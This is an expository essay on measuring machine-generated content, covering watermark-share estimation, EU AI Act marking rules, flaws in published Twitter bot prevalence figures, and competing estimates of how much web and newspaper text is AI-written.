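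A watermark can sometimes show how much of a text a model wrote. In *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) estimate ε, the share of the text that is marked. They treat the evidence from each token as a mixture that follows the distribution for marked text with probability ε and the known distribution for unmarked text with probability 1 − ε.

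For green and red lists, they prove that the share of marked text cannot be estimated, because the only evidence is the proportion of green tokens. The text with 80 green tokens out of 200 is 40% green, and γ = 0.25. A model whose tokens are green 40% of the time could have written all of it, or a model whose tokens are green 85% of the time could have written a quarter of it, since 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.85 is also 0.40. How often marked tokens are green depends on how much choice the model had at each word, which the person running the test does not know.

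Other watermarks, such as the Gumbel-max scheme that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, assign each token a number between 0 and 1 instead of a colour. The numbers for unmarked tokens are spread evenly over this range, while those for marked tokens tend to be closer to 1, so values near 0 come mostly from unmarked tokens. If the lowest tenth of the range contains only 5% of the tokens, instead of the 10% expected in unmarked text, about half of the text is unmarked, provided that the model had a real choice at most words. Li and colleagues build estimators of this share from the full distribution and show that no other method based on the same numbers can do substantially better.

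The result is the share of tokens whose watermark evidence is intact. This is lower than the share of words the model wrote, because changing one word also disturbs the evidence from the next few. SynthID-Text was not among the three schemes analysed. For a watermarked text, this share is still closer than a yes-or-no verdict to what a university with a rule on partial AI use wants to know.

### What the rules require

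Companies are marking text now mainly because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that it can be detected as artificial. According to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026), the marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026. The marketing site Switas says systems already on the market had until 2 December, and Anthropic also mentions a transition period.

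The Act does not require watermarks. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the Commission, lists watermarking as one of five approaches. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, and that providers therefore have to combine several. The Commission published the details in a code of practice on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*), but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by August.

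Machine-readable marks are separate from the visible labels that the Act requires for deepfakes and some published AI text. The Next Web points out that whoever publishes the material is largely responsible for those labels.

Signatories of the code also commit to providing a way to detect their marks. Nemecek and colleagues object that the code sets no common test protocol, names no independent auditor and creates no shared interface for checking a text against several companies' marks. Public access to text detectors is also limited. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector that anyone can use, but it is for images, video and audio. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*). Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers and educational institutions, and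 to some business customers. That list does not include individual writers who want to contest an accusation. A negative result would not clear them anyway, because text without a mark may come from a person, an unmarked model or a marked model whose output someone has rewritten.

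## How counts of bots became unreliable headlines

Researchers who counted bots on Twitter had no planted mark to look for and no calculated false-positive rate to subtract. Most of them published the uncorrected share of accounts that their program flagged. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) gave one such figure, estimating that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots, and it has been repeated ever since.

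### Where 9–15% came from

For three months from October 2015, the team monitored a stream of about 10% of public tweets. They kept accounts with English-language profiles that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during the three months. This left about 14 million accounts, which they scored with an early version of Botometer.

To turn the scores into a count, they needed a threshold. They chose the one that correctly classified the most accounts with known labels, and applied it to the 14 million. They repeated this several times, training the program on a different mixture of two sets of labelled accounts each time.

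The first set was the honeypot collection from 2009 and 2010, with about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. For the second, the team drew 3,000 accounts from the 14 million, 300 from each tenth of the score range, and had four volunteers label them "human", "bot" or "undecided". The volunteers saw examples but got no precise rules, and spent about half a minute on each account. Two volunteers who labelled the same account agreed 75% of the time.

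The model trained only on the honeypot accounts put the share of bots at 9%, the one trained only on the volunteers' labels put it at up to 15%, and models trained on mixtures gave figures in between. Varol and colleagues explain that the honeypot had caught simple bots, most of which scored around 0.9, while the newer bots scored around 0.6 and looked more like people. A model trained only on the simple bots would miss many of the newer ones. But the volunteers' judgement was the only evidence that the accounts scoring around 0.6 were bots. If the volunteers had mistaken some unusual people for bots, the second model would have learned to do the same, which would also have raised its estimate.

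The 9% and 15% figures are the shares of accounts flagged by two differently trained models, not the two ends of a margin of error, and neither is corrected for false flags or missed bots. The team measured error rates on its labelled accounts, where 15% of the humans were flagged and 11% of the bots were missed. Correcting for these rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a bot prevalence of zero for the 15% share and a negative number for the 9% share.

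This does not mean that Twitter had no bots. The volunteers' sample contained as many high-scoring accounts as low-scoring ones, so it overrepresented people who resembled bots, and the false-positive rate among the 14 million was probably lower. When the team weighted the sample to match the 14 million, the honeypot model agreed with the volunteers on 86% of accounts. Suppose that this also held at the threshold behind the 9% figure, so that the model misclassified 14% of accounts. If every flag was wrong, the remaining errors were missed bots, and 5% of accounts were bots. If every flag was right, all the errors were missed bots, and 23% of accounts were bots. The published data fit any share in between.

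The threshold probably raised the count because it suited the share of bots among the labelled accounts. Bots made up about half of the honeypot set. They made up about a third of the volunteers' set, by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's count of the accounts that still existed in 2019. They were much rarer among the 14 million accounts, even by the team's own estimate.

### What the citations left out

Varol and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that such estimates depend heavily on how bots are defined and how sophisticated they are, that very sophisticated bots might have fooled the volunteers, and that it was unclear how to label partly automated accounts. They also sampled accounts with high scores. One group mostly shared activity from YouTube and Instagram or linked to news articles, and the team thought some of these accounts might belong to people who had stopped using Twitter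 but left a connected app running.

Their abstract already omits the restriction to English. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review article, also omits "active" and puts the share of Twitter *users* who are bots at 9–15%. It defines social bots as covert accounts designed to impersonate humans, a definition that does not fit an abandoned account that still shares its owner's YouTube activity. Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023), in *Just Another Day on Twitter*, likewise cite the estimate as a share of Twitter accounts, although Varol was on their team.

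The restriction to active accounts matters because few people tweet as often as the 2017 sample required, about once a day for three months. Pfeffer and colleagues collected every public tweet from one day in September 2022, and more than 95% of the accounts that posted had posted only once or twice.

The upper figure came from one version of Botometer and was then built into the next, as the 15% share of bots that the CAP assumes. Researchers who counted accounts with a high CAP were therefore relying partly on the 2017 count and its uncorrected errors.

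Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, though critical of Botometer, cite the 2017 paper for the 15% share of bots in their simulation, so their finding that only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots also depends on that estimate. If the real share was lower, Botometer did even worse than they reported.

### Two thirds of the links

Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) estimated that bots had posted 66% of the tweeted links to popular websites. The researchers sampled 1.2 million English-language tweets with links from the summer of 2017 and used Botometer to classify the accounts that posted them.

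Pew Research Center counted an account as a bot if it scored above 0.43 on Botometer. According to Engadget's *Study says Twitter bots share 66 percent of links to popular websites* (2018), Botometer's own guidance described scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as uncertain, and a technology columnist who wrote all his own tweets scored 0.37, just below the threshold. The researchers chose 0.43 because they had labelled 100 accounts by hand and found that a threshold below 0.5 classified them most accurately. Pew also reported that the results were not very sensitive to this choice. But 100 accounts are too few to measure a false-positive rate closely, and the report's other evidence was a study that put Botometer's accuracy at 86%, the same figure as the 2017 model's agreement with the four volunteers.

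The 66% is also a share of links, not of accounts. If 10% of accounts post 18 links each and everyone else posts one, the 10% post two thirds of all links. In Pew's sample, the 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to popular news sites, while the 500 most active humans posted 6%. Wrongly flagging a few such accounts would have changed the 66% figure considerably, and Varol and colleagues had found that their program tended to wrongly flag unusually active people and organisations' accounts.

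The report used the term "suspected bots" throughout and counted partly automated accounts among them, but its subtitle attributed the links to "automated accounts – not human beings". The Jakarta Post's *Bots, good or bad, dominate Twitter conversation* (2018) extended the finding from links to all of Twitter. The Daily Dot reported that a majority of the *accounts* sharing links were automated, which the study had not measured.

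### Different thresholds, different units

Studies varied in their choice of threshold as much as in what they counted. In *Red Bots Do It Better*, Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) studied nearly a million accounts that had tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections. They used a threshold of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.5 and classified 21.1% of the accounts as bots. Those accounts had written 30.6% of the tweets.

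They gave two reasons for lowering the threshold to 0.3. The first was that Botometer's developers had rescaled the scores in version 3, so that 0.3 had the same sensitivity as 0.5 in earlier versions. This is a sound reason for changing the number, though it keeps any problems with the old threshold. The second was that bots had become more sophisticated. That is an expectation about the result, and lowering the threshold to match it was bound to increase the number of accounts counted as bots. The scores also had some peaks around 0.3, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the classification of many accounts.

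Pfeffer and colleagues used BotometerLite, a simplified version that needs only one tweet per account. On the day they studied in September 2022, 40.2 million accounts posted 375 million tweets, and nearly 20% of the accounts scored above 0.5. Recently created accounts scored much higher than old ones. The team suggests that simple bots do not survive long, but the program may also have given new accounts higher scores whether or not they were bots. The team describes the 20% as accounts with bot-like behaviour and says that a fair estimate would require Twitter's internal data.

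| Study | Threshold | What it counted | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | Most accurate on labelled accounts | Active accounts with English-language profiles | 9–15% |
| Pew Research Center | 0.43 | Links to popular websites | 66% |
| Luceri and colleagues | 0.3 | Accounts tweeting about the midterms | 21.1% |
| Keller and Klinger | 0.76 | Followers of German parties | 9.9% |
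| Pfeffer and colleagues | 0.5 (BotometerLite) | Accounts that posted on one day | Nearly 20% |

The thresholds cannot be compared directly, because the developers changed the scale between versions, and each row covers a different population. Apart from the 2017 estimate, the lowest figure for accounts comes with the highest threshold. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the German count with the same threshold and a newer version, they got 51.8%.

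Other researchers used the CAP instead. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser mention a study by Zhang and colleagues that counted accounts with a CAP of 0.25 or higher as bots. By Botometer's own calculation, an account with a CAP of 0.25 is three times as likely to be human as to be a bot. Because the CAP assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, an account reaches 0.25 if its score is only 1.9 times as common among bots as among humans.

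### Twitter and Elon Musk

Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022, and the board accepted. The company had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 5% of its "monetisable daily active users" were false or spam accounts. Musk doubted this, put the deal on hold, and then tried to use the disagreement as grounds for ending it, as Assenmacher and colleagues recount. He completed the purchase in October.

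Varol (2022) argued in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that people had to agree on what a bot was and which accounts to count before anyone could settle the matter. Twitter was looking for false and spam accounts, and it let developers run automated ones. An account that automatically posts earthquake warnings is a bot by Botometer's definition but not a spam account by Twitter's, while fake accounts that a person runs by hand are false accounts but not bots. Yang and Menczer, two of Botometer's developers, drew the same distinction in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) and added that it was unclear what Musk meant.

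The two sides of the debate also calculated the share of bots from different totals. Twitter counted the people and organisations that logged in on a given day, an average of 237.8 million in the second quarter of 2022, many of whom only read. Outside researchers mostly see accounts that post, and Varol points out that they cannot see accounts that neither post nor follow anyone. But Twitter's total left out dormant accounts that someone could activate later.

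Nearly 20% of the 40.2 million accounts in Pfeffer and colleagues' data is about 8 million, which is 3.4% of Twitter's 237.8 million daily users. If all 8 million were bots and counted as daily users, and all the users who did not post were genuine, then "20% of accounts" and "under 5% of users" would both have been correct. These conditions are unlikely to hold exactly. Accounts that exist only to inflate someone's follower count may never post, and Twitter warned that the real number of false accounts could be higher than its estimate. Still, an outside count of 20% would not have shown that the company was wrong.

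Twitter also had evidence that outsiders lacked, such as IP addresses and phone numbers. That gave it a better chance of recognising fake accounts, but outsiders could not repeat its count.

Yang and Menczer thought a single percentage for all of Twitter was of little use, since discussions of cryptocurrency contained more automated activity than discussions of cats. In *BotPercent*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the share of bots in each community separately. They combined several kinds of detectors, trained them on data from 1.2 million accounts, and calibrated their scores so that, for example, about 70% of accounts with a score of 0.7 are bots.

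The researchers tested the system on ten communities in which exactly half of the accounts were labelled as bots. The full system overestimated the share by 3.9 percentage points. Without calibration, the estimate was 23.8 points too high, and without the models that analyse the network of accounts, it was 33.8 points too low. The same community could have appeared to contain 74% bots or 16%, depending on which parts of the system the researchers switched on. The 3.9-point error may be an underestimate, because the collection that supplied the test communities also supplied some of the training data.

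Tan and colleagues then applied BotPercent to two polls that Musk held on Twitter after the takeover, one on reinstating Donald Trump's account and one on whether Musk should resign as chief executive. They estimated that 8–14% of the users who had liked, retweeted or commented on the polls were bots, and concluded that bots could have changed both outcomes. But nobody outside Twitter knew who had voted, so this percentage is not the share of voters who were bots. Even if it were, it would not support the conclusion for the second poll, which Musk lost by 57.5% to 42.5%. If bots had cast 14% of the votes, all against him, he would still have lost among humans, by 43.5% to 42.5% of all votes cast.

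### An average of unlike figures

In *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, also from 2022, Ferrara combined seven earlier studies and concluded that spam accounts made up about 12.5%, plus or minus 2%, of all Twitter accounts. He had written or co-written six of the seven studies, including the 2017 estimate and the midterm study.

Only four of them gave a share of accounts. One covered active English-speaking users, and the others covered people discussing the 2016 US election, the 2017 leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, and the 2018 midterms. Political arguments attract both bots and unusually active people, so an average of these groups is a poor estimate for Twitter as a whole. It is unclear how Ferrara arrived at 12.5%, since the plain average of the four figures is about 16%. The studies also counted bots, which his survey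 distinguishes from spam accounts and describes as not inherently bad.

Ferrara gives a range of about 18–30% for the share of content. His table includes Pew's 66%, but he does not explain why his range excludes it.

He considers the estimates "reliable and robust" because the studies reported accuracies above 80% and often above 90%. Some of these numbers do not measure accuracy. The 99.4% he lists for the midterm study is the percentage of accounts lacking a Botometer score that Twitter had suspended. The 90–94% he gives as the accuracy of the 2017 study is a range of ROC-AUC scores. He also reports that study's annotator agreement as 88%, but the volunteers had agreed 75% of the time. Even a true accuracy of 80% would be poor support for his estimate, because if the estimate were right, a program that flagged no accounts as bots would be 87.5% accurate.

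### Why similar results were weak evidence

Ferrara also relied on the studies' agreement with one another. Several of the figures are similar, but the 2017 estimate, the German study, the midterm study and the 2016 election study all used Botometer. A program that wrongly flags many people in every population will report a similar share of bots in each. Suppose it flags 10% of humans and catches 70% of bots. In populations with 0%, 2% and 4% bots, it would flag 10%, 11.2% and 12.4% of accounts. Three teams could publish these figures and conclude that they had confirmed one another, even though most of the accounts they counted as bots belonged to people.

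Using a second program helps only if it makes different mistakes. The studies of the Macron leak and of the 2017 Catalan referendum, also on Ferrara's list, used separate models. But researchers trained many such models on the same public collections of labelled accounts, so the models may have learned the same errors. Ferrara quotes a comparison by Alipur and colleagues in which Botometer and a rival, TweetBotOrNot, mostly caught the same bots in benchmark collections, where other researchers had already labelled the accounts. The same passage cites an earlier finding that the two programs had hardly any bots in common on political tweets, the kind of material people actually used them on.

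Reading the accounts, or using another method that does not depend on the score, would give better evidence. When researchers read the flagged accounts in the vaccine and mask debates, almost none turned out to be bots.

Missed bots are harder to deal with. Cresci and colleagues argue that nobody can collect a representative sample of bots, because operators hide them and nobody knows how many hidden networks exist. This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that the training data were biased, but it also undermines the 9–15% estimate. Without a representative sample, nobody can measure a detector's sensitivity for Twitter as a whole, which the Rogan-Gladen formula requires. Checking flagged accounts by hand can then give only a minimum number of bots.

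### Six ways to get a count wrong

A published figure could go wrong in six ways, and fixing one left the others in place:

- Definition: Botometer's developers counted accounts that software partly controls, Twitter counted false and spam accounts, and many readers took both to mean fake people.
- Denominator: a share of links became a share of accounts, and a share of very active accounts became a share of all users.
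- Threshold: researchers chose values from 0.3 to 0.76 on scales that changed between versions, sometimes because they expected more bots.
- Uncorrected errors: they published the flagged share without subtracting false flags or adding missed bots, even when they had measured some error rates.
- Shared tool: several teams used Botometer, and its developers built the 2017 estimate into later scores, so similar results were not independent.
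- Undisclosed data: Gallwitz and Kreil could obtain only one team's list of bots, so outsiders could not check whether the accounts behind most headlines belonged to people.

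## Estimates of how much text is AI-generated

Estimates of the share of text that is AI-generated range from 9% to 50%, about as wide a spread as the bot counts had. But this time the researchers described their populations, detectors and thresholds in enough detail to show where most of the spread comes from.

The highest figures come from Graphite, a firm that helps companies attract visitors through search engines. Its *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025) reported that new AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024, and its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) put each at half. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 35% of newly published websites contained AI text by mid-2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues,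 2026), from the Pew Research Center, which had earlier counted the links that bots posted on Twitter, found signs of AI on 10% of English web pages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reported that Pangram flagged 9% of American newspaper articles. The most elaborate estimate, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, is about 24% of web pages.

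| Study | What it counted | Detector and rule | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, 2025 | New English articles up to May 2025 | Surfer, over half the text AI | None | About 50% |
| Graphite, 2026 | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, mostly AI | None | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Longest paragraph of newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | Pangram 3, "AI" or "AI-assisted" | None | About 35% |
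| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram, score of 0.2 or more | None | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram, score of 0.2 or more | None | 35% |
| Newspaper audit | 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers, summer 2025 | Pangram 2, "AI" or "mixed" | None | 9.1% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, thresholds set for 1% false positives | False flags and missed texts | 23.6% |

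Open Pangram is a free version of Pangram's detector that anyone can download.

### New pages and all pages

Bestvater and colleagues got both 10% and 35% from the same kind of sample. They drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web roughly once a month. The 10% figure is lower because a snapshot from July 2026 includes pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT. Among pages published later, the share was 35%.

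The second figure is based on only the 10–15% of sampled pages that have a machine-readable date. Pew Research Center warns in its methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that these pages are not a random selection. If the undated pages had the same AI rate, about a quarter of all the pages in the July 2026 snapshot would have to be newer than ChatGPT, and nobody knows whether that many are.

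Pew Research Center notes that Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues' figure describes pages that the Internet Archive first saved around the middle of 2025. Pew's covers pages dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including early 2023, when few people published AI text. If both teams had counted in the same way, the two figures should have differed.

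The distinction between new and existing pages also helps reconcile two findings about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Over the same period, Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all web pages grew by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025. A constant share among new pages keeps raising the share among all pages. For example, if new pages replace a fifth of the web each year and half of them are AI text, a web with 10% AI pages would reach 18% after one year and 24.4% after two.

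But in this example the yearly increase shrinks from 8 points to 6.4, whereas Visokay and colleagues measured an acceleration, so something else must have changed too. Site owners may have published more pages or rewritten old ones, or AI text may have spread to product pages and company websites, which Graphite excludes.

### Which texts count

Graphite kept only pages that were at least 100 words long, had a publication date and carried a hidden label identifying them to search engines as articles. Many companies publish such pages to attract visitors, and the researchers describe AI as a cheap alternative to paying a writer hundreds of dollars. One would therefore expect this part of the web to contain the most AI text. The researchers also report, from a separate study, that AI articles mostly do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. AI text therefore probably makes up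 much less of what people read than the half of new articles that Graphite estimated.

Dolezal and colleagues covered all kinds of pages, but they judged each by its longest paragraph, so a page counts as AI text if that paragraph is AI-generated, whatever the other paragraphs contain. According to Visokay and colleagues, they also took one address per website, which gives a plumber's site as much weight as a national newspaper's. That matters because AI text is most common on little-known sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with links from many well-linked sites. For August 2026, they estimated that AI text made up 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and 27.5% in the least connected one. The two least connected groups, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal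 sites, account for almost four fifths of the growth since 2021.

The newspaper figure is an average over very different publications. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. By topic, the rate ranged from 4.3% for war and conflict to 27.7% for weather. Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports from one owner, Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for them. It flagged opinion pieces in three national newspapers about six times as often as their news articles, mostly because of guest writers.

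A pattern found in one population of text may not hold in another. For example, Pangram flagged 8% of the English newspaper articles and 31% of those in other languages, about four fifths of which were Spanish. On the web, Visokay and colleagues estimate the reverse, with 32.8% for pages in English and 17.0% for pages without any English. Both may be right, because a local American paper with a Spanish edition has an obvious use for a language model and most Spanish-language websites do not.

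The estimates also define AI text differently. Graphite counted an article as AI text if a model had written most of it, so an article that a model had only lightly edited counted as human. The newspaper audit included "mixed" articles, which made up 43% of those flagged. Excluding them would have lowered its main estimate to 5.2%.

### How much the errors matter

Graphite's 2026 study did not correct its estimate for detector errors, but doing so would hardly change the result. The three detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles dated before ChatGPT's release and missed 1.1% of the articles the researchers generated with current models. At these error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula changes the estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. The single detector in the 2025 study wrongly flagged 4.2%, which partly explains why the older figures are 3.3 points higher than the newer ones.

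The 1.7% is surprisingly high, however. Pangram's rate in this test was 1.84%, more than a hundred times the company's old figure of 1 in 10,000. The most likely reason is that some of the "old" articles do contain AI text. Graphite relied on publication dates but took the text from Common Crawl data of March 2026, and an owner can rewrite an article from 2021 with AI without changing its date. The newspaper audit found a reporter who appears to have republished older stories in AI-assisted versions. AI text in the old articles would also explain why three competing detectors had such similar rates. A publication date is thus weaker evidence of human authorship than a copy that an archive saved at the time.

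The newspaper audit has a cleaner control, 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, of which Pangram flagged five. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 190 of the audit's 186,507 newspaper articles, or about 1% of those it did flag. This makes it less likely that Pangram was wrong about the 108 articles it labelled as AI and GPTZero cleared, though the control articles came from national papers and included no local news. Three of the audit's eight authors work for Pangram.

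Bestvater and colleagues measured no error rates for their sample, but Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false flags explain at most a tenth of the 10%. To see whether the choice of program mattered, they also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial Pangram 3.3. Pew reports that the two programs agreed on 96% of pages but had a kappa of only 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. If the two programs flagged about equally many pages, these figures imply that more than a third of the pages flagged by one were not flagged by the other. The totals were close because the disagreements went both ways.

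Much of the public confusion came from how the results were described, not from error rates. Graphite claimed in its first title that AI now created more articles than humans, while the news site Axios headlined its report on the same study *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). In 2026 Graphite wrote that AI had drawn level with humans, and Axios ran the headline *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Both versions fairly describe a share of 50%. In its 2025 report, Axios also mentioned a 2022 estimate from the police agency Europol that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, but no measurement has come close to that share.

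### How two detectors can correct each other

Visokay and colleagues wanted an estimate for the whole web that allowed for the detectors' mistakes. An earlier study of Wikipedia, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024), shows the main idea on a small scale. It set GPTZero and Binoculars to flag at most 1% of articles from before March 2022, then ran both on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. GPTZero flagged 156, Binoculars flagged 96, and both flagged 45. Among the old articles, GPTZero had flagged 39 and Binoculars 31, with none flagged by both.

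The researchers subtracted the 1% from GPTZero's rate and reported 4.36%, which is a minimum because it leaves out the AI articles that GPTZero missed. The overlap between the two lists can be used to estimate how many it missed. Subtracting about 29 false flags from each list leaves 127 AI articles for GPTZero and 67 for Binoculars. GPTZero flagged 45 of Binoculars' 67, or about two thirds. If it flagged two thirds of all AI articles, there were about 190 of them, or 6.5%. This assumes that the two programs' misses are independent. If both tend to miss the same articles, the true number is higher.

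Visokay and colleagues applied this reasoning to 5,118,347 pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. For each snapshot, they sampled 20,000 websites from six PageRank groups, including every site in the top group, and then sampled pages at random within each site. They weighted the results to match the number of pages of each kind in the full snapshot. They excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of all pages.

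They next measured how often the detectors wrongly flag web pages. They had set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a benchmark. But on pages from the 30 snapshots before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. Mixed-language pages make up a quarter of the web pages in the study, so false flags on them alone would amount to about 7% of all pages. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the sites' templates caused them, rather than the prose. The rate was higher on the longest English pages (5.9%) than on those of medium length (2.2%).

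Visokay and colleagues checked whether any of these old pages were AI text by running the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of them. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged none of those and only two others, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly mistakes.

Web pages aren't reliably labeled as AI-written, so sensitivity had to come from benchmarks. At first Open Pangram seemed to catch 89.9% of fully AI-generated English texts, but its developers had trained it on part of one benchmark. Without that benchmark, the figure fell to 72.5%. Overstating sensitivity makes the estimate of AI-generated text too low, because it understates how many texts the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues reckon that keeping the benchmark would have lowered their estimate by about a fifth.

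For English pages, they then combined Open Pangram with Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is. The next table shows how the two detectors' results combine for a hypothetical 10,000 English pages, 3,000 of them AI-generated. It uses the sensitivities that Visokay and colleagues measured on the RAID benchmark (72% and 73%) and the false-positive rates they measured on old web pages (4.5% and 3.0%).

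| Result | AI pages | Human pages | Chance that such a page is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 1,577 | 9 | 99% |
| Only Open Pangram flags it | 583 | 306 | 66% |
| Only Binoculars flags it | 613 | 201 | 75% |
| Neither flags it | 227 | 6,484 | 3% |

In reality only the totals of the four rows are known. The statistical model estimates the share of AI pages and the error rates that best reproduce these totals, separately for each combination of language, length, PageRank group and type of web address (such as .com or .gov). It uses the old pages and the benchmarks to keep the error rates within plausible limits. The estimated share of AI pages for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9–24.4%.

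The calculation treats the two detectors' mistakes as independent. This held for human text, where both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million old English-language pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. On AI text their misses overlapped somewhat, which biases the estimate downwards.

The model does not include Pangram 4, by far the most accurate of the detectors on old pages. Pangram 4 and Open Pangram come from the same company and tend to miss the same AI texts, so including both would have counted the same evidence twice. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram had missed and only 4% of those that Open Pangram had caught. The company also charges by the word, which would have made it expensive to run Pangram 4 on five million pages.

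### How far to trust the 24%

Binoculars, the second detector, contributed much less than the table suggests. If both detectors performed on web pages as they do on RAID, Binoculars should have flagged about 64% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. In the latest snapshots it flagged only 8–13% of them. Visokay and colleagues conclude that Binoculars is close to uninformative on web pages, and in practice the estimate depends on Open Pangram.

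With only one effective detector, it is hard to separate a growing share of AI text from a growing number of false positives, because both would make Open Pangram flag more pages. Visokay and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the error rates could change only once, after 2021, and only moderately. Of the 16 variations of the model they tried, those that kept this assumption and let the share of AI text change over time gave estimates of 22.3–24.2%. With no change in the error rates, the estimate rose to 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data were not enough to choose between this version and the main one. The interval of 22.9–24.4% therefore greatly understates the uncertainty.

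The model also seems to count some false positives as AI text. It estimates that about 1.9% of pages were AI-generated in December 2021, when Pangram 4 found almost none. This error may account for up to two of the 24 percentage points.

The estimate could also be too low if the detector misses more AI text than the model implies. The model starts from benchmark results and adjusts them to fit the web pages. For Open Pangram on English pages, the fitted values imply a sensitivity of at least 97% before 2022 and above 90% afterwards, compared with 72.5% on the RAID benchmark. If 72.5% were right, the same flags would mean that a little over 40% of English-only pages were AI text, instead of 32.8%. The higher sensitivity is believable, because RAID's texts come largely from 2023 models, while Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts that Dycke and colleagues' participants had written with much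 newer models. But the estimate depends heavily on sensitivity, which nobody has measured on web pages.

The evidence is even weaker for languages other than English. Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of the AI texts in a benchmark of other languages, and all of those texts came from 2023 models. The benchmark has no French, Spanish, Dutch or Japanese, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages that appear in none of the test sets. If the detector flags 7% of pages in some language and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the corrected share of AI text is 17% at a sensitivity of 36.3%, but under 9% at 70.8%, which Pangram 4 reached on the same benchmark. The model's estimate of the sensitivity was higher, at roughly 56%, and its variations gave non-English shares from 13% to 18%, or 22% with fixed error rates. The direction of the gap between English and other languages was the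 same in every variation that allowed AI text to grow.

Bestvater and colleagues at Pew and Visokay and colleagues both ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, a month apart, but for English pages the Pew team got 10% and Visokay and colleagues got 32.8%. The estimates differ partly because Visokay and colleagues dropped short pages. If 58% of English pages were long enough and none of the others contained AI text, 32.8% of the longer pages would be 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and footers before running the detector, and human text of this kind can make the detector miss AI text on the same page. Their threshold evidently flagged more human pages as well as more AI pages, since Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of old English pages in their study and about 1% in Pew's.

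Visokay and colleagues calculate that on Pew's terms their detector would flag 13–19% of pages. Pew's 10% falls below that range, although they write that the range "brackets" it, so some of the gap remains unexplained. Running Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,000 pages from August 2026 would do much to resolve it. Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4 on old pages and benchmarks but not on recent web pages. It wrongly flags about one in 10,000 old pages, so the sample would give a flagged share with almost no false flags to subtract and a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

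### Counting words instead of documents

Researchers can estimate the total amount of AI-generated text in a collection without labeling individual documents. Liang and colleagues, who had tested detectors on TOEFL essays in 2023, later estimated how much of the text in peer reviews and scientific papers had been modified by a language model. According to Visokay and colleagues, Liang's group inferred this from changes in word frequencies across the whole collection.

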